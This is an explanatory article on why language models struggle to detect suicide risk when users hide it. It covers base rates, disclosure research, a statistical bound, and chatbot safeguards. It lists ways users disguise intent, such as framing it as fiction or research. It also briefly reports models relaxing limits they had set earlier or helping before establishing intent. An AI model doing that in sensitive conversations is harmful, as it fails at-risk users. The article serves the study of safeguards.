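# Limits of suicide risk detection by language models when users conceal intent

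## What it means to detect suicide risk in a conversation

Suicide risk detection by language models means using these models to recognise, from what people write, that they may be thinking of ending their lives. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce and classify writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares this volume with that of dedicated crisis services. Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to crisis services.

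Some users with suicidal thoughts withhold them, deny them, play them down, or present them as fiction, research or another person's problem. This counts as concealment if the person knows the thoughts are there. Whether software can detect these people depends partly on engineering and partly on how "suicide risk" is defined, because researchers use the phrase for several different things.

### From thoughts to deaths

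Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Suicidal intent is the resolve to act on such thoughts. Clinicians and crisis lines often grade both with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview with five items on ideation. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) lists these items in increasing order of severity: a wish to be dead, active but non-specific thoughts of suicide, active thoughts that include a method, active thoughts with some intent to act, and a specific plan together with intent. Someone can therefore have considered how to die without resolving to do it.

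The CDC, the US public health agency, published uniform definitions of suicidal behaviour in 2011. A suicide attempt is non-fatal, potentially injurious behaviour towards oneself with any intent to die, whether or not an injury results. Suicide is death from such behaviour. Because any intent to die is enough, a person who half hoped for rescue has still made an attempt. Preparatory acts, such as writing a note or giving possessions away, are not yet an attempt because the potential for harm has not begun. The panel that drew up the definitions also rejected the popular term "suicidality" because it combines thoughts and behaviour, which differ greatly in frequency, causes and treatment.

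Serious thoughts of suicide are far more common than attempts or deaths. According to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, an estimated 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one, while 48,824 people died by suicide. That is nearly 300 adults with serious thoughts for every death. The first three figures come from a national survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). In the following year's survey, SAMHSA (2026) found serious thoughts in 5.3% of adults and attempts in 0.9%. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, the shares were 10.3% and 2.9%, so attempts were more common than among adults, both overall and relative to serious thoughts.

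Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Jollant and Leon (2024), in *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population*, pooled telephone interviews with 133,827 adults in France between 2000 and 2021. Of those who had thought about suicide in the previous twelve months, 7.7% had also attempted it in that time. The share was 13.8% at ages 18 to 25 and 4.8% at ages 56 to 75. The interviewers did not reach psychiatric inpatients or prisoners, and studies elsewhere have found rates from 2.6% to 37%, with the highest in special groups such as adolescents and army veterans. *Psychosocial factors that distinguish between men and women who have suicidal thoughts* cites a higher lifetime estimate, in which almost 30% of people who have suicidal thoughts eventually attempt suicide, about 60% of them within a year of the first thoughts.

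The usual explanation is that wanting to die and being able to act on the wish are separate processes. In the theory, as *When Losses Matter More* summarises it, depression and hopelessness are closely associated with suicidal thoughts but do little to distinguish people who attempt suicide from people who only think about it. Access to means and acquired capability matter more in the move from thoughts to an attempt. *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* describes acquired capability as a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. The French data partly fit this explanation. Among people with suicidal thoughts, current major depression was not significantly associated with an attempt, whereas an earlier attempt was associated with about 11 times the odds. But Jollant and Leon consider the evidence for distinct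 causes weak so far, since other studies have not always found the same pattern.

Suicidal thoughts also rise and fall in intensity, sometimes quickly, and most suicidal people are ambivalent (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026, *Suicide risk assessment*). The CDC warns that a person's own view of their intent can change within a few hours, so a correct judgement may be out of date by the next day.

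### Two meanings of "high risk"

Detection means recognising from what a person writes that they may be suicidal now. Prediction means estimating whether the person will attempt or die by suicide within a stated period, such as a month or a year. Researchers use "high risk" for both.

In Krishnan and colleagues' study, "high risk" describes the present. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels of severity, and the top two count as high risk. Nobody followed the writers afterwards. Ma and colleagues likewise classify a helpline call as high risk if the operator recorded a method, an intent or a plan during the conversation. The helpline is anonymous, and its records cannot be linked to callers' national identifiers. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses "risk detection" to mean labelling a text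 as suicidal ideation or not. In such studies, a flag, which is a classifier's mark that a message or conversation possibly shows risk, is correct when it agrees with the label.

Psychiatrists have more often used "suicide risk" to mean a forecast of death by suicide. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, notes that about 95% of patients whom clinicians judge to be at high risk will never die by suicide. Those judgements are usually wrong as predictions of death, but every one of the patients may have been acutely suicidal when assessed, and the judgements would then all be correct as detection. The same distinction applies to the Columbia scale, which records present thoughts and past behaviour. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* compared results from the scale's short version in a psychiatric emergency department with later deaths,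 and reports that at most 1.2% of the patients marked as high risk died by suicide, whatever the cut-off.

Detecting suicidal thoughts or intent in a conversation is different from predicting a suicide attempt. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she intends to kill herself tonight, but a month later she has made no attempt. Flagging her conversation was correct as detection but wrong as a one-month prediction, unless the flag led to help that prevented an attempt, which nobody may ever know. Suppose another user has no suicidal thoughts today but attempts suicide in the spring. Not flagging him was correct as detection but wrong as prediction. Such cases do occur. In studies cited by Teismann and colleagues, 11 to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

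Labels can blur the difference between current and past suicidal ideation. *Before the Labels* (2026) examined labels on clinical notes and found that 27.8% of the passages marked as present suicidal ideation contained wording that referred to the past. A classifier trained on such labels would probably flag people who mention an old crisis, although the study did not test this. It can also be unclear whether a label describes the harmfulness of a text or the danger to its author, which Krishnan and colleagues treat separately. Moderation tools, which platforms use to detect content that breaks their rules, address harmfulness. They may therefore flag a graphic scene by a novelist who is well and miss a quiet goodbye from someone at risk.

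### What a flag is worth

The accuracy of a flag depends on several quantities, which are easier to distinguish in an example with round numbers. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them are currently suicidal. A classifier scans their conversations with the following result.

| | Suicidal now | Not suicidal now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
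| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Here that is 80 of 1,070, or about 7.5%, and the other 990 flags are false alarms.

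Sensitivity and specificity combine into the likelihood ratio, which expresses how many times more common a sign is among true cases than among others. The classifier flags 80% of true cases and 10% of everyone else, so the ratio is 8. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A base rate of 1% means prior odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by 8 gives odds of 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8 in 107, again about 7.5%. The flag makes it far more likely that this person is suicidal, but they are still much more likely not to be.

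A classifier's precision changes with the base rate. In Ma and colleagues' sample, 30% of the calls were high risk. Multiplying prior odds of 30 to 70 by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives a probability of about 77% that a flagged call is high risk. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately collected more posts from underrepresented risk levels, and roughly 65% of their final sample was in the two most severe levels. They warn readers not to project alert volumes from that mix. High precision on a crisis forum therefore implies very little about precision among people who mostly want help with homework or code.

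Base rates are even lower for prediction. Teismann and colleagues repeat a calculation by the psychologist Craig Bryan for a hypothetical scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A positive result would be right 96% of the time in a group where 20% die by suicide, but 1.3% of the time across the United States, at 13 deaths per 100,000 people. A claim to predict suicide must also name a period to be checkable, and shorter periods have lower base rates because fewer people die in a week than in a year. In a model of patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues apply one set of accuracy figures to several periods. The positive predictive value is 1.28% for suicide within a year and 0.15% for suicide within a week. The weekly figure is closer to the period someone considers when deciding on an emergency response.

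Concealment affects detection through the likelihood ratio. If some users hide their intent so well that the classifier flags them only as often as people with no suicidal thoughts, the ratio for them is 1, and neither a flag nor its absence changes the odds. In the table, an unflagged user's probability of being suicidal falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but that figure is an average over open and guarded users, and the operator cannot tell which kind a given user is. The figure also depends on who was in the original test. If most of them spoke openly, the measured sensitivity of 80% is too high for a population in which many people do not, and by one estimate 50 to 60% of suicidal people tell no one. Sensitivity and specificity also vary between populations. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, which pooled studies of expressed ideation as a sign of later suicide, found that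 sensitivity rose and specificity fell in populations where more people voiced such thoughts.

### The chatbot as an observer

A clinician can watch a patient's face, examine them, read their records, phone a relative and return to a question the patient dodged. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes clinical assessment as a judgement that combines a person's language, circumstances and, above all, past behaviour, the strongest predictor of suicide. Most AI systems have no access to that history. A chatbot typically has only text. It cannot examine anyone or read medical records, and it often retains nothing from earlier chats, even if the user described a suicide attempt in one of them. Moderation tools may score one message at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The company that runs the chatbot can test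 detection by comparing its flags with human readers' judgements, but it cannot test prediction because it usually never learns what happened to the user. A chatbot does have one advantage in that people talk to it at length before, during and after a crisis, at hours when no clinician is available, so it sometimes has more of a person's own words than any clinician has heard.

Getting help to a suicidal person through a chat can involve five steps: disclosure, detection, prediction, review and action. The user must reveal some sign of suicidal thinking, openly or in disguised form, and a system must recognise it. Someone may then estimate what the user will do later, and a person or a second system may check the flag before the service acts, by showing a crisis line's number or calling the emergency services. Cases missed at one step can be lost to later ones, since a reviewer who reads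 only flagged conversations will never see those the classifier missed.

A service can try to respond to suicide risk without predicting who will die. Teismann and colleagues describe a severity-based approach, in which clinicians match care to how serious a patient's current suicidal thoughts and plans appear, much as doctors do with chest pain. They concede that this approach still faces the statistical problems of prediction. Most people who seem severely suicidal will not die by suicide in the near term, while some who seem less suicidal will. Detaining someone against their will because of severity alone also raises much the same objections as detaining them because of a prediction.

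## What people at risk reveal and what they hide

Disclosure, the first of the five steps, often does not happen. Many people who die by suicide told nobody beforehand that they were thinking of it. Some were hiding suicidal thoughts, but others were never asked, or had no such thoughts when they were asked.

### Voiced thoughts as a test for later suicide

Catherine McHugh and colleagues (2019) measured how often people voice suicidal thoughts before dying by suicide. In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, they pooled 71 studies of 4.67 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Each study recorded whether people had earlier expressed suicidal ideation, which the researchers treated as a test for later suicide. Most studies followed current or former psychiatric patients, and the others drew on primary care, the general population, the armed forces and prisons.

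| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 86% | 81% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

So about 59% of the people who died had expressed no suicidal thoughts at the earlier point, and the share was nearly 80% outside psychiatric settings. The predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed a group forward in time, for an average of 9.1 years. Even over that period, fewer than 2 in 100 people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide.

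The pooled figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 (41% divided by 14%), so the odds of later suicide are roughly three times as high once a person voices suicidal thoughts. Not voicing them multiplies the odds by about 0.7 (59% divided by 86%), so silence is only slightly reassuring. In four studies that recorded suicide plans, having a plan was associated with 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with 3.2 times for ideation of unspecified severity. The studies behind these averages differed widely, with sensitivity ranging from 0 to 97%.

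*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* reports a much higher figure from structured evaluations of American veterans. Clinicians had recorded suicidal ideation in 128 (89%) of the 144 evaluations that preceded a suicide within 30 days. The difference is probably due in part to the shorter interval and to who was chosen for evaluation. Clinicians had also recorded ideation in 67% of the evaluations that were not followed by a suicide within 30 days, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.3. When most people in a group have suicidal thoughts, asking about those thoughts identifies most of those who will die but does little to distinguish them from the rest.

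### Silence without concealment

The 59% does not measure how many people concealed suicidal thoughts. McHugh and colleagues point out that their studies usually recorded ideation once, at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years. They add that people who had expressed none probably developed it closer to their deaths.

Suicidal thoughts can also change much faster than that. Researchers track them by prompting people on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people with a recent suicide attempt rated their thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, and a person could go from weak to intense ideation within a few hours. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 such studies, also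 concludes that ideation varies substantially over time. According to earlier work cited in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, it can change within minutes. Someone who denies suicidal thoughts a few hours before an attempt may therefore be telling the truth.

In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Washington State, identified 42 adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine depression questionnaire. They interviewed 26 of them. Many said they had had no such thoughts when they filled in the form. Some had answered for how they felt at that moment in the doctor's office, although the question covers the previous two weeks. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of these described attempts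 they had not planned at all. One man said he never feels suicidal for days beforehand and acts at once when he does, but would have said yes if someone had asked whether he was emotionally overwhelmed. Other patients knew they were having suicidal thoughts and hid them. The study does not give the number of patients in each group, so it is unclear what share hid their thoughts.

Sometimes a patient's records don't mention suicidal thoughts because nobody asked about them. Sellin, Waern and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, reviewed the records of 468 people in Sweden who died by suicide after specialist treatment for a physical illness. Only 24% of the records mentioned suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the last two years of life. In their final month, 168 of these people saw a doctor at a specialist clinic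 for physical illness, and the doctor recorded a suicide risk assessment for 29 of them (17%). Similarly, when a conversation with a chatbot never mentions suicide, the user may have no suicidal thoughts or may not have been asked about them.

### How many people keep it to themselves

Surveys of people who report suicidal thoughts come closer to measuring concealment, because respondents know what they are withholding. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen et al., 2018) used a health survey of 14,322 Dutch adults, of whom 719 had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past year. Of those 719, 48% had not discussed it with anyone. The true share may differ, because only 39% of those invited took part and another 298 participants declined to answer the question about suicidal thoughts.

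*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues) pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants and found that 45.9% of people had told someone about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The estimate that 50 to 60% of suicidal people tell no one comes from this figure. Results varied widely between studies, and under the pooled model a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 12 to 82%. The rate also depends on the period covered. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. People have more chances to tell someone over a lifetime, and Hallford and colleagues also found more disclosure over longer periods. For detection, the share who tell someone during the current episode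 is more relevant, and it is probably lower.

People in treatment often do not tell their clinician about suicidal thoughts. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told that professional about the thoughts, though more than half of this group had told someone else. *Non-disclosure of suicidal ideation in psychiatric inpatients* (2021) found that 51.5% of 171 inpatients had withheld some information about suicidal ideation during their stay.

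Denial shortly before death is harder to study because researchers depend on what staff wrote down. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the hospital charts of 76 patients who killed themselves in hospital or soon after discharge. Among the 50 patients whose charts held the information, 78% (about 39 people) had denied suicidal thoughts the last time the subject was recorded. The study had no comparison group, and surviving inpatients may deny suicidal thoughts just as often. Some of the denials may also have been true, since the charts showed symptoms easing and returning within days. Still, 21 of the 76 patients had a current agreement with staff not to harm themselves when they killed themselves. Busch and colleagues conclude that a denial alone is not a reliable basis for judging risk.

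Later work suggests a somewhat lower rate of denial. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies published between 2000 and 2021. In the review, about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them when a professional or researcher asked. About half of those who died by suicide, and 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the week or month before.

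Studies disagree on whether people in the most danger are more or less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. In the Dutch survey, people with frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress were more likely to have told someone. Among the young Australians, those who had attempted suicide had about three times the odds of having told their clinician. But Hallford and colleagues found less disclosure among people who died by suicide than in community samples, and the inpatients who withheld information had more symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for an acute state of entrapment and agitation. If telling someone leads to help that prevents a death, people who told nobody will be over-represented among the dead, even if most people in severe danger do speak. This may explain part of the disagreement.

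### Reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts

The best-known finding about why people hide suicidal thoughts is that they fear being sent to hospital. It goes back to Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), in which 66 psychotherapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist briefly explained why in writing. Seventy percent feared practical consequences of some kind outside therapy. Involuntary hospitalisation was the main one, and clients expected it even for mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. Blanchard and Farber suggest that clients weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits, and sometimes overestimate the risks. The sample is small, and in a dissertation on the same subject Blanchard notes that men and minority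 clients are under-represented.

Among the young people McGillivray and colleagues studied, the most common reason for not telling a clinician was doubt that the disclosure would stay confidential. One of the Kaiser Permanente patients imagined that disclosure would lead to handcuffs, sirens and a call to his wife. Another wanted her clinicians to feel that they were helping, and a few did not want to worry anyone.

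In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 98 widely viewed TikTok videos about lying to therapists or doctors, all made without a researcher or clinician asking. Ninety of the videos gave a reason for lying. In 34% of these, disclosure led to something like punishment, most often a hospital stay. In 31%, the speaker was managing other people's feelings or impressions. Nine videos described pretending to get better. The search terms included the word "lying" and the sample favoured popular videos, so the percentages reflect what attracts an audience and cannot be generalised to all patients.

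Most of these reasons concern what the listener might do or feel. Some researchers expect people to tell a chatbot more because a confession cannot hurt it and it cannot detain anyone by itself.

### Whether people tell machines more

The evidence partly supports this expectation. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites a study by Lucas and colleagues in which US service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual human interviewer than in the standard assessment after deployment. However, the standard assessment was also an official procedure with possible consequences for their careers, so the difference may not be due only to the machine. In one study that Obegi reviewed, nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of the thoughts may have passed, but Psychiatric News reports the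 same pattern between paper forms and face-to-face interviews. Hallford and colleagues also found less disclosure in studies of what people said aloud than in studies of what they wrote online.

Some users explain why they confide in AI. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of adolescents, one participant said of AI, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human." Another liked being able to complain without feeling like a burden.

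Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 adults with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. The question was about intentions, and people may act differently during a crisis in the middle of the night.

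In a trial of the mental health chatbot Sona, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*) gave 650 adults with at least mild symptoms a fixed questionnaire inside the app. On one item, 133 of them (20.5%) reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next 30 days, the users' conversations with the chatbot set off only 50 alerts for suicidal ideation, some possibly from the same person. Clinicians reread the available conversations of users who had reported such thoughts or set off an alert, and found no further case of active ideation that should have raised one. The classifier therefore does not seem to have missed many open statements. The users may have said little about the subject, or their thoughts may have been passive or already over. The app had also told them that a clinician might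 telephone, which Glasner and colleagues acknowledge may have led some to underreport.

In an earlier phase of the same trial, a clinician screened 22 users who had reported such thoughts on the questionnaire, and 15 of them answered no to every question. This looks like the same gap between app and telephone answers, though the questionnaire item is broader because it also covers self-harm without a wish to die.

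People seem more willing to report suicidal thoughts in writing than aloud, and more willing when a form asks than when they must raise the subject themselves. A chatbot that asks about suicidal thoughts is therefore likely to learn more than one that waits for the user to mention them. None of these studies compares what the same person tells a chatbot and a clinician when disclosure would have the same consequences, so the size of any advantage for chatbots is unknown.

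### Forms of concealment in chat

An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes patients who falsely deny suicidal thoughts, others who admit the thoughts but deny having a plan, and others who admit a plan but hide an earlier attempt. It also cites a 2016 study by Blanchard and Farber, in which 31% of psychotherapy patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Written conversation with a machine allows other kinds of concealment, and the kinds differ in how much evidence they leave for a classifier to detect.

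Some users stay silent about suicide and talk instead about work, a recipe or a broken relationship. Any sign of risk then has to come from their mood, vocabulary or timing.

When a user is asked about suicide and denies being suicidal, a system that treats the denial as conclusive will rate them as safer than before, even though something earlier in the conversation presumably prompted the question.

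Some users play down their suicidal thoughts, admitting to them but making them sound old, passive or trivial. The system then detects the thoughts but underestimates their severity. On the Columbia scale, it may record someone with a specific plan as having only a wish to be dead. This error makes little difference if a service shows everyone the same helpline number, but a service that reserves human responses for severe cases may never send one to this person.

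A user can **disguise** suicidal intent by writing openly about suicide but presenting it as fiction, research or another person's problem. Novelists, students and worried friends write the same kind of text honestly, so a classifier that flags all of it will raise many false alarms. Direct testing is needed to determine how well models tell these cases apart.

**Warning signs can be spread over separate conversations.** A user might mention a loss one day, sleeplessness the next week and a farewell later on, and no single conversation looks alarming. People also do this without meaning to hide anything, because they come back to a chatbot whenever something is on their mind. In either case, a system that reads each conversation alone can miss the pattern.

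A person can combine these forms or move between them. Someone who begins with a disguised question and gets a kind answer may speak plainly ten minutes later, so a model can sometimes still detect risk in a user who conceals it at first.

### The limit in principle

No classifier can detect a difference that is absent from its data. Suppose that suicidal users who conceal their thoughts produce the same texts, in the same proportions, as users who are not suicidal. Any classifier flags some set of possible texts, and a user's text is equally likely to fall into that set in both groups. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

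A more capable model would have the same limit, because the limit lies in the text. Lowering the threshold does not help either, because the system flags concealing users at the same rate as ordinary users. To catch half of the concealing users, it would have to flag half of all users.

The argument extends to cases where something does leak. Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If *f* is the share of non-suicidal users whom a classifier flags and *V* is the distance between their texts and those of concealing users, then

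sensitivity for concealing users ≤ *f* + *V*

When *V* is 0.1 and the system flags 5% of ordinary users, it can catch at most 15% of the concealing ones.

Overall sensitivity depends on how many people conceal. Let *d* be the share of suicidal users who disclose, *s*(open) the sensitivity for them and *s*(hidden) the sensitivity for the rest. Among *N* suicidal users, *dN* disclose and the classifier flags *d* × *s*(open) × *N* of them. The other (1 − *d*)*N* conceal, and it flags (1 − *d*) × *s*(hidden) × *N* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

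overall sensitivity = *d* × *s*(open) + (1 − *d*) × *s*(hidden)

Suppose 40% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them, which is close to the lower end of Hallford and colleagues' estimate, and the classifier catches 95% of open cases and 5% of hidden ones. Overall sensitivity is then 0.38 + 0.03, or 41%. The match with McHugh and colleagues' 41% is a coincidence, because their figure is for predicting death and this one is for detecting present thoughts. The next table changes one value at a time.

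| | *d* | *s*(open) | *s*(hidden) | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 41% |
| Perfect detection of open cases | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Better detection of hidden cases | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 53% |
| More people disclose | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 59% |

Detecting every open statement adds two percentage points. Raising the share of users who disclose from 40% to 60% adds 18, without any change to the classifier. The real values are unknown for any chatbot, and people may disclose more or less to a chatbot than to one another. But where most suicidal users conceal their intent and the system already recognises open statements well, the remaining gains come from more users disclosing and from detecting whatever traces concealment leaves.

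### Traces that concealment may leave

The assumption that people who hide suicidal intent show no other sign of risk is an extreme case, and the clinical record gives reasons to doubt it. Busch and colleagues also rated the charts for anxiety and agitation, and found that 79% of the 76 patients had at least one of them at a severe or extreme level during their last week. One patient denied suicidal thoughts several times while pacing, wringing their hands and telling staff that they feared their own impulses. Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*. Some had denied suicidal ideation when a clinician last asked, but for most of the 157, clinicians had noted anxiety or agitation and problems with sleep in the final 30 days.

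Such signs are common among people who are not about to die, though neither study can show how common. In the veterans' evaluations, which do allow a comparison, clinicians had noted anxiety as a warning sign in 42% of the evaluations that preceded a suicide within 30 days and in 29% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Direct preparations for suicide were a stronger sign, with a ratio of about 4, but appeared in only 16% of the evaluations before a suicide. Pacing and hand-wringing would also not be visible in text.

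Psychologists have tried to get around self-report with the implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words into categories. In the suicide version, people who sort faster when words about death and words about themselves share a key are taken to associate themselves more strongly with death. Matthew Nock and colleagues gave this test to 157 patients in a psychiatric emergency department and reported in 2010 that those with a stronger association had about six times the odds of attempting suicide in the next six months. The test added information beyond what patients and clinicians predicted. Later studies have had less consistent results. Even a reliable version would be of little direct use to a language model, because it requires a person to cooperate with a timed task, which an ordinary chat does not include. Still, these findings suggest that people can carry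 signs of risk that they do not report.

A language model can examine word choice in any chat. In 2018 Mohammed Al-Mosaiwi and Tom Johnstone compared 63 internet forums and found that those about anxiety, depression and suicidal ideation contained far more absolutist words, such as "always" and "completely", than control forums did. The differences exceeded 3 standard deviations, and the suicidal ideation forums contained more of these words than the anxiety and depression forums. These effects are very large, but they compare averages for whole forums, which vary much less than individual writers do. The people posting had also chosen a forum on the subject, so they were not hiding it from their readers.

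Such effect sizes can be converted to sensitivity if a marker is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of non-suicidal users, a classifier would detect 93% of concealing users at a difference of 3.14 standard deviations between individuals. It would detect 20% at a difference of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, and 13% at a medium difference of 0.5. In the example above, a medium difference would raise overall sensitivity from 41% to about 46%, and a large one would raise it to 50%.

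## How chatbots look for signs of risk

When a user writes something that hints at suicidal thoughts, a chatbot service can detect it in several ways. The language model that writes the replies may respond to the hint, a separate classifier may scan the conversation, and a stored note may make the hint available in later conversations. The chatbot can also ask the user about suicidal thoughts. These methods use different information, so they miss different people.

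### The model's own reading

A language model produces a reply by continuing a text, which consists of the system prompt (the company's standing instructions) followed by the conversation so far. It can do this without producing any assessment of the user. Often the only evidence that it has recognised a risk is a change in the reply, such as a helpline number or the absence of a dangerous detail.

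In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described two ways it influences Claude's replies in sensitive conversations. The system prompt on its website claude.ai includes guidance on such conversations. The company also uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for appropriate answers. It bases the rewards partly on feedback from people and partly on its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company trains its models using detailed guides to these conversations. OpenAI also uses a router, software that chooses which model answers, to send the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to particular models.

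This reading can fail simply because the text contains too little, or, less obviously, because of the model's own earlier replies. A model continues a text, so it tends to stay consistent with what is already there, including its own side of the conversation. Anthropic tested this by having newer models take over partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through a feedback button and which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. This matters for concealment because a user who begins with a disguised question and gets a cooperative answer has set a pattern, which the model may follow even after the signs of risk become plainer.

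Models can also fail to stick to a judgement they have already made. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that company policy experts who read test conversations found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. These observations cover many kinds of harmful requests, so they do not show how often either happens in conversations about suicide.

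### A classifier that flags the topic

Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan active conversations on claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to a helpline, a chat with a trained person or other local help. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings of these services.

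The banner also appears when a conversation centres on fiction about suicide or self-harm. Under Anthropic's published protocol, its detection systems should also recognise requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. Fiction and concern for someone else are two common ways for users to disguise their own risk, and the systems cover both without having to determine whether a user is doing so.

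Suppose that among 10,000 users, 15 present their own suicidal thoughts as fiction and 300 others write about suicide for ordinary reasons, in texts that look the same. No classifier can separate the two groups from these texts, but one that flags the topic can show a banner to all 315. Fewer than 5% of the people who see it are suicidal. That share is far too low to justify sending the police to someone's home, but it can justify a banner, because an unneeded one distracts a novelist only for a moment.

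The banner is easy to show, but it is a weak response. It offers a phone number to people who may be hiding their thoughts because they fear what happens after such a call. It does nothing for those who never mention the topic, and some users might learn to avoid words that set it off. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its protocol gives the classifier's sensitivity or false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many open statements it misses, let alone disguised ones. The protocol covers only Anthropic's own consumer app, though Anthropic encourages other companies that build products on Claude to add comparable safeguards.

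OpenAI faces the same trade-off when it estimates how many users are at risk. It writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is the basis for the figure of 1.2 million users. That estimate counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out most people who disguise their intent and everyone who stays silent.

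### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which partly address the problem of warning signs spread over separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes on earlier conversations that may bear on a serious risk. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to such a concern, and can then treat an ordinary-looking request with more care. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, which it does not specify, and separates them from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account.

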